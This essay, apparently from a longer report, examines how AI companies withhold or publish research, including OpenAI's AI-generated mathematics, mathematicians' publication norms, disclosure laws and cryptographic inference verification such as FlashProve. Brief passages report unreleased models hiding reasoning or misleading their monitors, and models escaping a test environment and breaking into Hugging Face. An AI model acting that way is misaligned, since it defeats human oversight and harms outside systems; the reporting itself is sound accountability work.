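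Talking about danger can also be good advertising, a suspicion Gizmodo reported. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them as trying to convince investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version of Mythos generally available, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the risk of hacking changed its plans.

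Outsiders can learn more about whether a company withholds information for fear of misuse or for profit by looking at cases where the two motives would lead it to act differently. If a company refuses to publish its water use, fear of misuse is a poor explanation. If it calls a technique dangerous and keeps withholding it long after rivals have published it, the danger probably isn't the main reason. A disclosure that helps competitors is some evidence of a motive besides profit.

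In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal measurements of how well its models predict the next piece of text in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On the scale he used, where lower is better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Developers usually treat such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought it more urgent for the industry to agree on safety measures, including limits tied to such scores.

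In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi thanked OpenAI for publishing its scores despite a real disadvantage to itself. That disadvantage was limited, because the scores showed rivals how good OpenAI's models had become but not how to match them. The score for GPT-4, a model more than three years old, was unlikely to help anyone catch up. Outsiders also can't check the scores, because OpenAI measured them on its own private code. OpenAI proposed using such scores to set safety limits, but Pachocki gave neither a first limit nor a date. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's head of AI objected that different companies' scores are not directly comparable. A common limit would also restrain OpenAI's competitors, so the disclosure could serve the company's interests.

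Outsiders can therefore sometimes show that a stated reason doesn't fit what a company withheld, but they can rarely prove what its real reason was. They don't always need to prove it to judge the decision. If releasing Mythos would have helped attackers before defenders could patch their software, Anthropic was right to wait, even if it also wanted to save computing power. A company has no good reason to withhold a fact that could help neither criminals nor rivals, even if it sincerely fears the fact would help them.

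### Models that stay inside the company

A company may keep a model internal for ordinary reasons. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which seemed more capable than Mythos. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to release. Its staff nevertheless used Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic admitted that it was less confident in its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

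By late 2026, the gap between public and internal models had become a safety question. Axios reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased systems far more capable than the ones they sold, and that some of these systems had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* describes a debate inside the companies over whether to keep future models for internal use only, or even to stop training new ones. Axios relied on more than two dozen sources, so its report is stronger evidence than one employee's complaint, but outsiders could not repeat the tests those sources described.

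Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" (quoted in IBTimes UK, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*). Limiting access can keep a model away from criminals, but it does not stop the model from causing harm itself. OpenAI had already acknowledged that two of its models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Secrecy also means fewer people can notice such behaviour early.

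OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even when doing so was costly. Some employees still feared that executives would put profits first. A company that holds back a finished model loses sales, but it still benefits if its own staff can keep using the model to write code and produce data for the next one.

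## Which norms govern publication, and did developers follow them?

Most scientific rules about what researchers must share along with a claim apply only to people who want to publish in a particular journal or conference. Journals and conferences can reject a submission, but they can't stop a company from putting its results on its own website. In September 2026, a group of mathematicians wrote rules for that situation. A week later, OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts.

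### What journals and conferences require

*Nature* requires authors to share their data, code and materials promptly and without undue restrictions as a condition of publication. Authors who want to withhold something must tell the editors when they submit the paper. The editors then decide whether to accept the restriction or refuse the paper. They published the papers on Google's breast-screening system in 2020 and AlphaFold 3 in 2024 without the code. In both cases, the developers released more only after other scientists complained publicly.

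Editors have a reason to publish papers without code. If they refuse a paper, the company can post an unreviewed report on its website, as Isomorphic Labs did with its drug-design engine. Reviewers have at least examined a published paper, and they may get missing details added, as DeepSeek's reviewers did. But each exception makes it harder for editors to refuse the next company that asks for one.

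Machine-learning conferences rely more on checklists. At NeurIPS, one of the largest, authors must state whether they describe their experiments in enough detail to reproduce, whether they share code and data, and how much computing power they used. The organisers reject papers without the checklist, but authors may answer "no" if they explain why, and they don't have to release code. If a paper depends on a closed model, the organisers expect other researchers to have some way of checking the results, such as access for registered users. OpenAI's claims about how its model produced the October results would have failed even that mild condition, because nobody outside the company could use the model.

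Neither kind of rule applies to a company post or repository. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof system, working with a second program, had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It published its full account of AlphaProof's method in *Nature* in November 2025, so other researchers waited 16 months for information that an editor would have wanted at the start.

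### The Leiden Declaration and the medallists' letter

Mathematicians had long relied more on custom than on written rules. After a conference at Leiden University in September 2025, a working group of 16 researchers spent eight months drafting the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which makes recommendations for individuals, institutions, governments and industry. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and hundreds of mathematicians signed it, according to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*.

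Three of the group's complaints directly concern companies. Mathematical results now often reach the public through press releases or blog posts, without a paper or the other information scientists need to evaluate them. Models trained on published work frequently fail to cite it. Researchers who lack access to AI, or who don't want to depend on companies whose values they reject, may lose out on university jobs and grants. A company could answer the first two complaints by publishing a paper with every announcement and searching the literature properly first. The third is harder to answer without giving people access to the model.

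When OpenAI published its ten results in August 2026, it expressed "deep respect and understanding" for people worried about AI's effect on the field, including the declaration's signatories, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*. It also said that results had to be attributed honestly. It published a long paper that day, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. In September OpenAI announced more than 100 further results without a paper, which was the practice the Leiden group had complained about.

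That month, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published an open letter called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argued that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, as quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*. In the past, solving a famous problem usually required new ideas that others could use elsewhere, so the number of solved problems was a fair guide to what the field had learned. If a model solves a problem and nobody can follow the proof, that number still rises. The medallists also complained that companies rushed to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate the new methods and cite earlier work.

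The letter described a problem but gave companies little guidance. Its signatories wrote that the outcome would depend largely on the people who control the technology. *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026) reports that nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the letter by 22 September.

### An advisory group with no power to decide

OpenAI responded to the letter by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians and the company agreed to set up an independent body instead, and the mathematicians invited others to join. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Martin Hairer. They are unpaid, publish their recommendations and offer advice to any AI company whose models could greatly affect mathematics. The Institute for Advanced Study provides legal and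 technical support. Hairer writes that members have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public, apart from "the obvious confidentiality requirements".

The group says on its website that it has no power to make decisions at any company. Hairer acknowledged that AI companies could ignore its advice, and he expected them to present whatever it said in a way that suited their publicity. He joined anyway, partly because he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about a company's conduct after refusing to tell it how to do better. He also feared that a refusal would let OpenAI portray them as "out of touch luddites".

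In a comment on Hairer's post, Jerome Buzzi doubted that the advice was needed, because the companies could easily have hired mathematicians to explain academic standards if they had cared about them. He is probably right that ignorance wasn't the main obstacle. But outsiders can compare published advice with what the company then does, which they can't do with a hired consultant's advice.

### What AGMAI asked companies to do

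The group asked mathematicians for their views and received over 600 replies. It published its conclusions on 29 September in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), and said a "clear plurality" of respondents supported them. A plurality can be less than half. Respondents also chose to take part, and the survey asked about OpenAI's announcement of results without details, which had annoyed many people. The replies are good evidence that many mathematicians wanted these rules, but not that most did.

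The text opens with a request that AI companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* attributes this request to the group's fear of a two-tier system in which companies outrun everyone else and alienate mathematicians from their own subject. Capucci (2026), writing on Mastodon, approved of this opening. He also noted a later remark that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to their best models. If every mathematician could use the same model as OpenAI's staff, there would be only one tier, and much of the case for stopping the tests would disappear.

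The remaining recommendations are for companies that proceed anyway, and they depend on whether any person understands the result. A mathematician who fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it should follow the old customs of posting a preprint, submitting the paper to a journal and giving talks where colleagues can ask questions. The gluon formula of February 2026 comes close to this case, since its human authors had verified it and could take responsibility for it.

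If nobody understands the paper yet, the company has to do more of the work itself. It should search the literature for related ideas and cite them, even if its model found them independently. It should have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper with a friendly introduction and precise statements. It should also publish details of how it got the result, and formalise the proof where it can.

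Some of these requests address problems that mathematicians had already encountered. AGMAI calls for every formal proof to come with a "challenge file", which states the theorem separately so that software can check that the proof establishes exactly that statement. It also suggests machine-readable links between the written paper and the code. Such links might have made it much easier for Bastounis and colleagues to discover that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code contained different proofs.

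The group also wants companies to pay for the work of understanding what they release, in proportion to its importance and complexity. It wants non-profit institutions that already distribute research funding to decide who gets the money, rather than the companies or AGMAI.

### How the October release compares

OpenAI released its manuscripts seven days after the recommendations appeared and said it had drawn on the group's advice in deciding how to publish them. The table compares the main recommendations with what outsiders received on 6 October.

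| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model | Not met |
| Find and cite related work | Cited some earlier work, but readers found results that others had already proved | Partly met |
| Write each proof as a conventional, readable paper | Published manuscripts, some with explanations that readers could not make sense of | Partly met |
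| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository | Not met |
| Record later changes | Published changelogs and promised to keep old versions public | Met |
| Name the model | Called it an "internal frontier model" | Not met |
| Publish the prompts | Published none | Not met |
| Summarise the reasoning behind each result | Published summaries for ten of 372 families | Partly met |
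| Give the time and computing cost for each result | Gave one average, in hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking | Partly met |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Formalised about 42% of the main results | Partly met |
| Explain how it chose the problems | Explained the purpose of the test, but left unclear who had written the problems | Partly met |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave the approximate number posed, but no exact number of failures | Partly met |

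The verdicts on citation and readability are the least certain, because nobody has assessed all 722 manuscripts. Hector Pasten thought the papers he looked at cited other authors better than OpenAI's earlier papers did. Tom's Hardware reports in *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* that researchers who spoke to The Verge found nonsensical explanations, meaningless formulas and work that others had already done. Both accounts could be true of different manuscripts.

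Press reports also count the formalised results differently. Tom's Hardware reports 300, about 42% of the 722 manuscripts. That matches the usual figure of 42% if each manuscript has one main result. But if the usual figure refers to the 372 families, OpenAI had formalised only about 156. Either way, most of the release had no Lean proof.

The norms rated "partly met" were met to very different degrees. OpenAI summarised the reasoning for fewer than 3% of the families, but it went most of the way towards reporting its failures. It could easily have gone further. In May, Google DeepMind's researchers claimed that their AlphaProof Nexus system had solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, about 2.5%, The Indian Express reported. Readers can calculate that success rate from the published figures, even though it is unflattering, but they can't calculate OpenAI's because they don't know how many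 solutions it left out.

OpenAI followed one of the recommendations fully and several in part, so Peter Woit's claim in *Slopocalypse* that it "completely ignored" them is too strong. But counting rows in the table and concluding that OpenAI mostly complied would be just as misleading, because the company's clearest failure was on the request to stop, which AGMAI put first.

Lack of time can explain some of the other shortcomings. A week was not long to rewrite hundreds of papers and search the literature behind each one, although OpenAI could have postponed the release. But naming the model or copying out the prompts would have taken almost no work. OpenAI may have wanted to keep competitors from using something in the prompts. If the prompts did little more than state the problem, though, publishing them would have revealed very little. If they contained valuable advice on how to tackle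 it, readers needed to know that to interpret the claim that most papers came from a single prompt.

AGMAI did not say whether OpenAI had complied. It wrote that this was "ultimately up to the mathematical community to assess". Woit said he couldn't understand that statement, because the group was in the best position to judge. Its caution about the quality of the papers was reasonable, since nine unpaid mathematicians could not have assessed them within days. It had less reason to be cautious about the model's name and the prompts, because anyone could confirm in a few minutes that they were missing. OpenAI had mentioned the group's advice in its announcement, so the group's silence left readers free to assume that it was satisfied. According to Infobae, the Institute for Advanced Study did repeat that it did not endorse testing hard problems on models that other researchers can't use.

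### Who should see a result first?

On 25 October AGMAI advised companies against choosing who sees their results first. The next day OpenAI announced that five physicists had its Yang–Mills manuscript and that three computer scientists had spent ten days with its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. AGMAI promptly called for the release of the Yang–Mills material, arguing that understanding should develop in the open, with the same access for everyone. It saw "no scientific reason" to wait any longer, because OpenAI had said it was waiting for the Lean version and now said that version was complete (quoted by Mastodon user theHigherGeometer, 2026).

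Even ten days of early access to a proof is a long head start. When the Yang–Mills code appeared, other groups published AI-written explanations of it within hours. In the week before the announcement, the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics held a programme on AI and particle theory. Woit supposed, in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, that some of those present knew what OpenAI had and could not talk about it.

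The company also gains credibility from its chosen readers' reputations. Many people will take a claim more seriously if they hear that a Nobel laureate is examining it, even before he has reached a conclusion. A company that picks its own examiners can also pick friendly ones. OpenAI chose its readers sensibly for the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but nothing obliged it to, and outsiders learned of the choice only afterwards.

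The case for giving expert groups early access depends on what they can do with the extra time. The specialists on the Exponential Time Hypothesis used their ten days to make the argument more readable, which gave everyone else a better paper. In their open letter, however, they still treated the question of who should see AI results early as unsettled.

The physicists' committee defended a longer wait. It had found that OpenAI's test theorem was too weak and that the manuscript did not properly credit earlier work. Douglas and colleagues compared their check to moderation at arXiv, the main preprint server in physics and mathematics, which holds papers for a few days before posting them. They also said they wanted a policy they could apply to anyone. They offered to review other people's work on the same theory and received several submissions, but those researchers could still publish whenever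 they liked.

A commenter on *The Shepherds Release the Flock* replied that the comparison with arXiv fails because OpenAI had already announced its claims. The commenter said the proper comparison would be a server that posted extraordinary titles and abstracts but withheld the papers.

Immediate release isn't always much better for readers. Levent Alpöge and Ethan Sussman posted their work on Yang–Mills theory publicly as they went along. Woit credited them for that, but described their claimed proof of the four-dimensional case as tens of thousands of pages of unchecked text in a "useless form". Hardly anyone could benefit from the text, even though everyone had the same access to it.

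The arrangement for the Exponential Time Hypothesis did the least harm of those tried so far. OpenAI said nothing in public until the paper was ready, the delay was short, and the code came out with the announcement. Three people still had an advantage that AGMAI thinks nobody should have. Having a professional society choose the experts would at least take that choice away from the company.

### Refusing to help, or helping on conditions

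The Association for Human Mathematics, which promotes mathematics as a human activity, rejected the October release the next day. AHM (2026) called publishing over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" rather than of scholarship, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It accused the company of claiming legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring AGMAI's central request. That accusation is largely fair, but OpenAI did follow some of the recommendations, so it did not show "total disregard for the norms of scientific research", as the association claimed.

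Members of one association of mathematicians promise not to work for or with AI companies, and not to use chatbots to write papers, lecture notes or books. They call this the "vegetarian" option. "Vegans" also give up AI in their research. The association had 752 members in early October, according to The Indian Express, and has since passed 1,000, according to *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA*. One of the vegetarians, Sam Raskin of Yale, complained that he constantly hears that Anthropic or OpenAI quietly pays people in leading positions in mathematics. He named nobody, so outsiders can't check this. But mathematicians could enforce a norm of declaring such payments much more easily than any norm for companies, because they could apply it to each other.

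A summit at Harvard on 22 and 23 October took a more cooperative line. Its 32 participants came from universities, government and industry, and one of their five working groups dealt with collaboration between universities and AI companies. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends lasting partnerships between the two, provided that mathematicians guide them and that people, especially trainees, remain at the centre. It accepts repositories for AI-generated results as a legitimate way to publish. However, it states that authors should collectively understand a paper in detail and take responsibility for its claims, and that no computer check can replace this. Any OpenAI paper in AGMAI's category of papers that "nobody yet understands" could not meet that standard.

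The summit's most useful idea may be to change what mathematicians reward. Participants want the profession to give less credit for first proofs, particularly those that AI tools can produce with little effort, and more for exposition, new questions and expertise in formalisation. They also suggest that, for now, departments might let job applicants leave out their future research plans. Woit had argued that OpenAI exploited a weakness in the field's incentives. Mathematicians earn credit by solving open problems, and in his view the company set out to take as much of that credit as it could. If first proofs earned less credit, a company would gain less from publishing hundreds of them in a day.

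Others are building places that no AI company controls to publish and discuss AI-generated mathematics. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, March 2026) had called for infrastructure designed around academic needs. A new archive called Hexagon accepts AI-generated papers if the contributor believes in good faith that they are correct and has tried to cite earlier work accurately. OpenAI might have struggled to give that assurance for all 722 manuscripts, since it warned that some of the unformalised ones could have problems. AGMAI had said that a repository with room for comments would be particularly useful, and in November a committee of mathematicians launched MathHelm (2026), a site for discussing AI-generated papers.

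OpenAI and Anthropic made their $5 million pledges to the Simons Foundation, an existing non-profit of the kind AGMAI preferred. But the pledges fund access to models, whereas AGMAI had asked for funding to help people understand the results. The sum is also modest, given that OpenAI said it spent millions on computing for the Navier–Stokes problem alone. At a Royal Society meeting, Ana Caraiani said that institutions in most countries cannot apply, and Hairer said that open models are no substitute because they can't compete with the best closed ones.

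Terence Tao told The Observer that Anthropic also pays mathematicians to formalise and write up solutions its models have found. This makes the solutions easier to read, but Tao pointed out that the company then chooses who writes the paper. AGMAI's principle that companies should not direct the development of understanding applies to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI.

### What could make a company comply?

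Journals have power over companies that want their approval. DeepSeek explained more about R1 because *Nature*'s reviewers asked, and refusing would have meant giving up the publication. OpenAI did not need a journal to win attention for its mathematics, and the laws that bind AI developers mostly cover matters such as safety and copyright, not how to publish a theorem. The remaining pressure comes from the opinion of mathematicians, who have not always taken a common position. According to Infobae, the Royal Society meeting ended without a joint statement or a date for further talks with the companies.

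Mathematicians have expertise that the companies want. OpenAI has repeatedly asked outside experts to check, explain or improve its results, and they could refuse unless it published the prompts and named the model. A general boycott would be harder to pull off because the company needs so few people. If 27 of the 30 specialists qualified to explain a proof refused, OpenAI could still form a group of three, the number it used for the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

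Public criticism may have had some effect. In August, OpenAI did not say how many problems its model had failed to solve. In October, a week after AGMAI asked companies to report that number, OpenAI disclosed roughly how many problems it had posed. The request may have prompted the change, but OpenAI had also reported all ten of its First Proof attempts in February, long before AGMAI existed. The Yang–Mills manuscript is a clearer example, because the committee released it after what its members called "a good deal of controversy". But the people who yielded were physicists, who have reason to care what their colleagues think of them. OpenAI had left the decision to the committee and did not have to concede anything.

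No major developer appears to have accepted AGMAI's first request. *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*, a newsletter by therandomarchivist, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released new mathematical papers between 23 and 25 November. The source is minor, but the main point isn't in doubt, because Alpöge had published his proof of the Riemann hypothesis only days before.

Mathematicians may share less of their unfinished work as a result. They have shared it voluntarily because colleagues did the same in return and usually gave credit. According to Tom's Hardware, Tristan Buckmaster told Business Insider that some early-career researchers now fear that their use of AI tools contributed to OpenAI's results, and may talk less openly about their research.

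## Can withheld work be checked in confidence?

A company that won't publish something may still show it to a regulator or to a reviewer who agrees to keep it secret. With recent cryptography, it can also prove a fact about a model without showing the model to anyone. In each case the public learns less than from publication, but more than from the company's word alone.

### What regulators receive

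Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to disclose different amounts to different audiences. The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities can ask for technical documentation covering the training method, the main design choices, the sources of the data, the computing power and the energy used. Firms that build products on the model get a narrower account of what it can do, where it fails and how to integrate it. The public gets a summary of the training material.

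A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 turns these duties into a form that marks who may see each item. Authorities, for instance, may see the amount of computation used in training, but customers may not. European officials may therefore be able to demand, for OpenAI's newer models, a figure that the company marked "Not disclosed" in the transparency index. But officials must protect trade secrets, and they see most of the documentation only if they ask for it. If the AI Office raises no objection to a model, outsiders can't tell whether it read the documentation and was satisfied or never requested it.

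California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model. They may redact trade secrets and details whose release would endanger security. If they do, they must describe the kind of material they removed and justify removing it, as far as they can without revealing it. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years. Suppose Fennimore AI redacts two paragraphs about a hacking test. Readers would learn that the paragraphs exist and roughly why they can't see them, which is more than they learn about a paper that DeepMind blocks. An investigator could later compare the justification with the unredacted text.

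New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and imposes broadly similar duties. Illinois' SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, so auditors will have to examine what a company does as well as what it writes. How much the public gains will depend on what the auditors are allowed to publish.

These laws are meant to serve safety and accountability, and none of them requires a developer to publish its research methods or explain how a model reached a scientific result. They may not fully apply to a model that stays inside the company. The AI Act's duties begin when a developer puts a model on the market, and its recitals exempt models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. A model that OpenAI used only to prove theorems might be exempt. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic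 risks from internal use, but those summaries would not need to include prompts or failed proofs.

The state laws may not survive in their present form. Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that would replace significant parts of state law with federal rules, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

### What a reviewer can vouch for

In October 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models would act on their own to sabotage people's work. METR read the unredacted report and agreed that the risk was very low, although it thought parts of the argument could have been stronger. Readers of the public version could not check the redacted passages, but they knew that an outside organisation had read them and accepted the conclusion.

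Approval means more from a reviewer who is willing to criticise. As thezvi notes, METR has more recently questioned a risk report's methodology while affirming that the risk was low.

A reviewer who reads a report sees only what the developer put in it. If Fennimore ran 40 tests and described 30, even the unredacted text would cover only 30. Someone working inside the company could ask staff about the other ten or find them in the records. This is the appeal of the "embedded evaluators" that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to accepting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

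There is little public sign yet of how far the companies have got. In mid-November, Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* still described much of the testing as internal. On the related matter of regular risk reports, Anthropic's written policy commits the company only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public outside review, as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

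The value of an embedded evaluator will depend mostly on what they may publish without the company's approval. An evaluator with access to the records of OpenAI's October run could count the problems the model failed to solve and publish the number without revealing a prompt or anything about the model. The public would then have to trust the evaluator's count, but not OpenAI's. If the company could veto publication, outsiders would learn only the numbers it approved.

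### When both sides have secrets

An evaluator may also have material it needs to keep secret. Suppose one has written 200 difficult questions to test whether Fennimore's model can help with a cyberattack. If the evaluator sends the questions to Fennimore's servers, the company can read them and train its next model to do well on them. If Fennimore instead sends the model's weights to the evaluator, its most valuable property could leak.

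A confidentiality agreement lets one side trust the other, but both sides can also rely on a trusted execution environment. This is a sealed area of a computer that runs a program while hiding the data from the computer's owner. It also signs a record of which program ran. Fennimore could load its weights, the evaluator could load its questions, and the machine could release only the score.

Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that this shifts the trust to the chip's manufacturer. A flaw in the manufacturer's software, or a theft of its signing keys, would undermine every statement the chip had signed. The protection slows the chip modestly. In tests Song cites on an Nvidia H100, it reduced throughput by 2.9% when the chip handled 64 requests at once, and by 15.4% when it handled one at a time.

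### Fixing a model in place

Cryptographic methods begin with a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties the developer to one exact model. A hash function produces the fingerprint by turning a file of any size into a string of fixed length, often 256 bits. If Fennimore changes a single weight, the string changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find another file with the same string. Cryptographers call this property "binding". Once Fennimore has published the fingerprint, it can't quietly swap the model and claim that nothing has changed.

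A commitment should also be "hiding", meaning that nobody can work out the secret from the fingerprint. A hash doesn't guarantee this if the secret is easy to guess. If Fennimore had committed to the answer "yes" or "no", anyone could hash both words and see which matched. Mixing in a long random number before hashing prevents this. An evaluator could use the same method to publish a fingerprint of its 200 questions before the test, and later show that it had not altered them after seeing the answers.

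For a very large model, the developer can build a Merkle tree by hashing the weights in pieces, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one string remains. With eight pieces, Fennimore could prove that one of them belongs to the committed model by revealing that piece and three hashes. With a billion pieces, it would need about 30 hashes.

A fingerprint identifies a model but doesn't show that the model is any good. Fennimore could commit to a poor model and call it its flagship. Song describes the Hollow-LLM attack, in which a developer fills a nominally huge network with weights that are zero or nearly useless, so that it takes little compute to run but still matches its fingerprint.

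The fingerprint is much more useful once someone has tested the model it identifies. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a workshop about verifying AI, notes that users or auditors could then tell whether the model they are using is the one that outside evaluators examined. When the final version of o3 did worse than the preview on the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzles, fingerprints could have shown immediately that the weights had changed, but not whether the change mattered.

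### Proving something without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, suppose Fennimore has a secret number *x* = 7. It publishes the fingerprint *y* = 13, which is the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by 23. It wants to show that it knows *x*.

1. Fennimore picks a random number *r* = 4 and sends the remainder of 2⁴ after division by 23, which is 16.
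2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, *c* = 3.
3. Fennimore calculates *r* + *cx* = 4 + 21 = 25 and sends the remainder after division by 11, which is 3. It divides by 11 because the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here.
4. The verifier raises 2 to this last number, which gives 8. It then multiplies 16, from the first step, by *y*³ = 13³, and gets 35,152. Dividing that by 23 also leaves 8, so the verifier accepts.

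Someone who could answer two different challenges after sending the same 16 could work out *x* from the two answers, so a cheat who doesn't know *x* can prepare for only one challenge in eleven. The verifier learns nothing about *x*, because the random *r* makes every answer in step 3 equally likely. With numbers this small, anyone could find *x* by trying all eleven possibilities, so real systems use enormous numbers. They also usually replace the verifier's challenge with a hash of the earlier messages, so that the company can produce the whole proof alone and anyone can check it later.

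Proving that a model wrote a reply is much harder, because the statement covers billions of multiplications. Redoing them all would take as much work as running the model, so the verifier can use random tests instead. Suppose a company claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives a third, *C*. The verifier picks a random column of numbers *v*, multiplies *B* by *v* and then *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* times *v*. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes a billion steps, while the test takes three million. If the arithmetic uses remainders, as above, and each number in *v* can take any of about 18 quintillion values, a wrong *C* has at most one chance in 18 quintillion of passing.

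Modern systems use more elaborate tests of this sort, which work on committed data and let the verifier check the result without seeing the tables. Anthropic uses proofs called zkSNARKs. Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026) lists what they should achieve: a verifier accepts an honest proof, nobody can forge one, the proof reveals nothing beyond the statement it proves, and checking it takes far less work than the original calculation.

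### FlashProve

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), a user today can't tell whether a reply came from the advertised model or a cheaper substitute, or whether an attacker tampered with it. With FlashProve, the provider commits to a model once, using a fingerprint of the model, and then attaches a proof to each reply. Anyone with the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply can check the proof.

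Anthropic tested FlashProve on a compressed version of Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open-weight model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the main measurements.

| What Anthropic measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of the model | About 400 billion parameters, roughly 17 billion of them active for each token |
| Time to commit to the weights | 39 minutes, which covers about 16 million requests |
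| Speed of proving | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Graphics-processor time, compared with ordinary processing of the same text | About 72 times across runs, 94 times at the heaviest load |

An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Anthropic's report, which Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) summarises. FlashProve would need about nine seconds at the speed in the table. Even at that speed, a provider that proved every reply would need many times as many processors. A provider could more easily prove a small random sample.

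The limit of 16 million requests comes from the need to keep the weights secret. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a competing system, reports that a FlashProve commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. Solberg's own system doesn't hide the weights, and he estimates that anyone who used such proofs for a closed model would leak the model after about 20,000 proofs.

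Anthropic's team used Lean to prove that the FlashProve protocol accepts honest proofs, rejects false ones and conceals the weights. The team acknowledges that its paper, the Lean version and the running code may not match, and people have to compare the Lean statements with the paper by hand. Bastounis and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release. FlashProve's fast C++ verifier has no formal guarantee, although it agreed with a slower Lean verifier on every test.

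The "zero-knowledge" system also does not hide everything about a model. The architecture remains visible, and Anthropic warns, according to Infobae, that the time taken to produce a proof might leak information about the weights. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic describes the code as unmaintained and has announced no plan to use it in its Claude services.

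### The model in the proof and the model in the product

FlashProve proves what a special version of the model would output, which may differ from what customers receive. Ordinary AI chips use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each step, so the order of the steps can change the answer. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A busy server may add the same numbers in a different order from one moment to the next. Solberg notes that if this changes one token, it changes every later one too.

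A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer, so FlashProve uses a version of the model that works in whole numbers. Solberg reports that this version's preferred next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. If each token had a 93.2% chance of matching, independently of the rest, a reply of 50 tokens would match throughout about 3% of the time, and one of 100 tokens less than 0.1% of the time. This is consistent with Ticong's finding that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position, which means that an honest provider would have failed a test requiring such a match on all 192.

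FlashProve has an optional rule that tolerates some deviation but gives weaker assurance. A cheaper model would often choose acceptable tokens too, so loosening the rule makes a substitute harder to detect.

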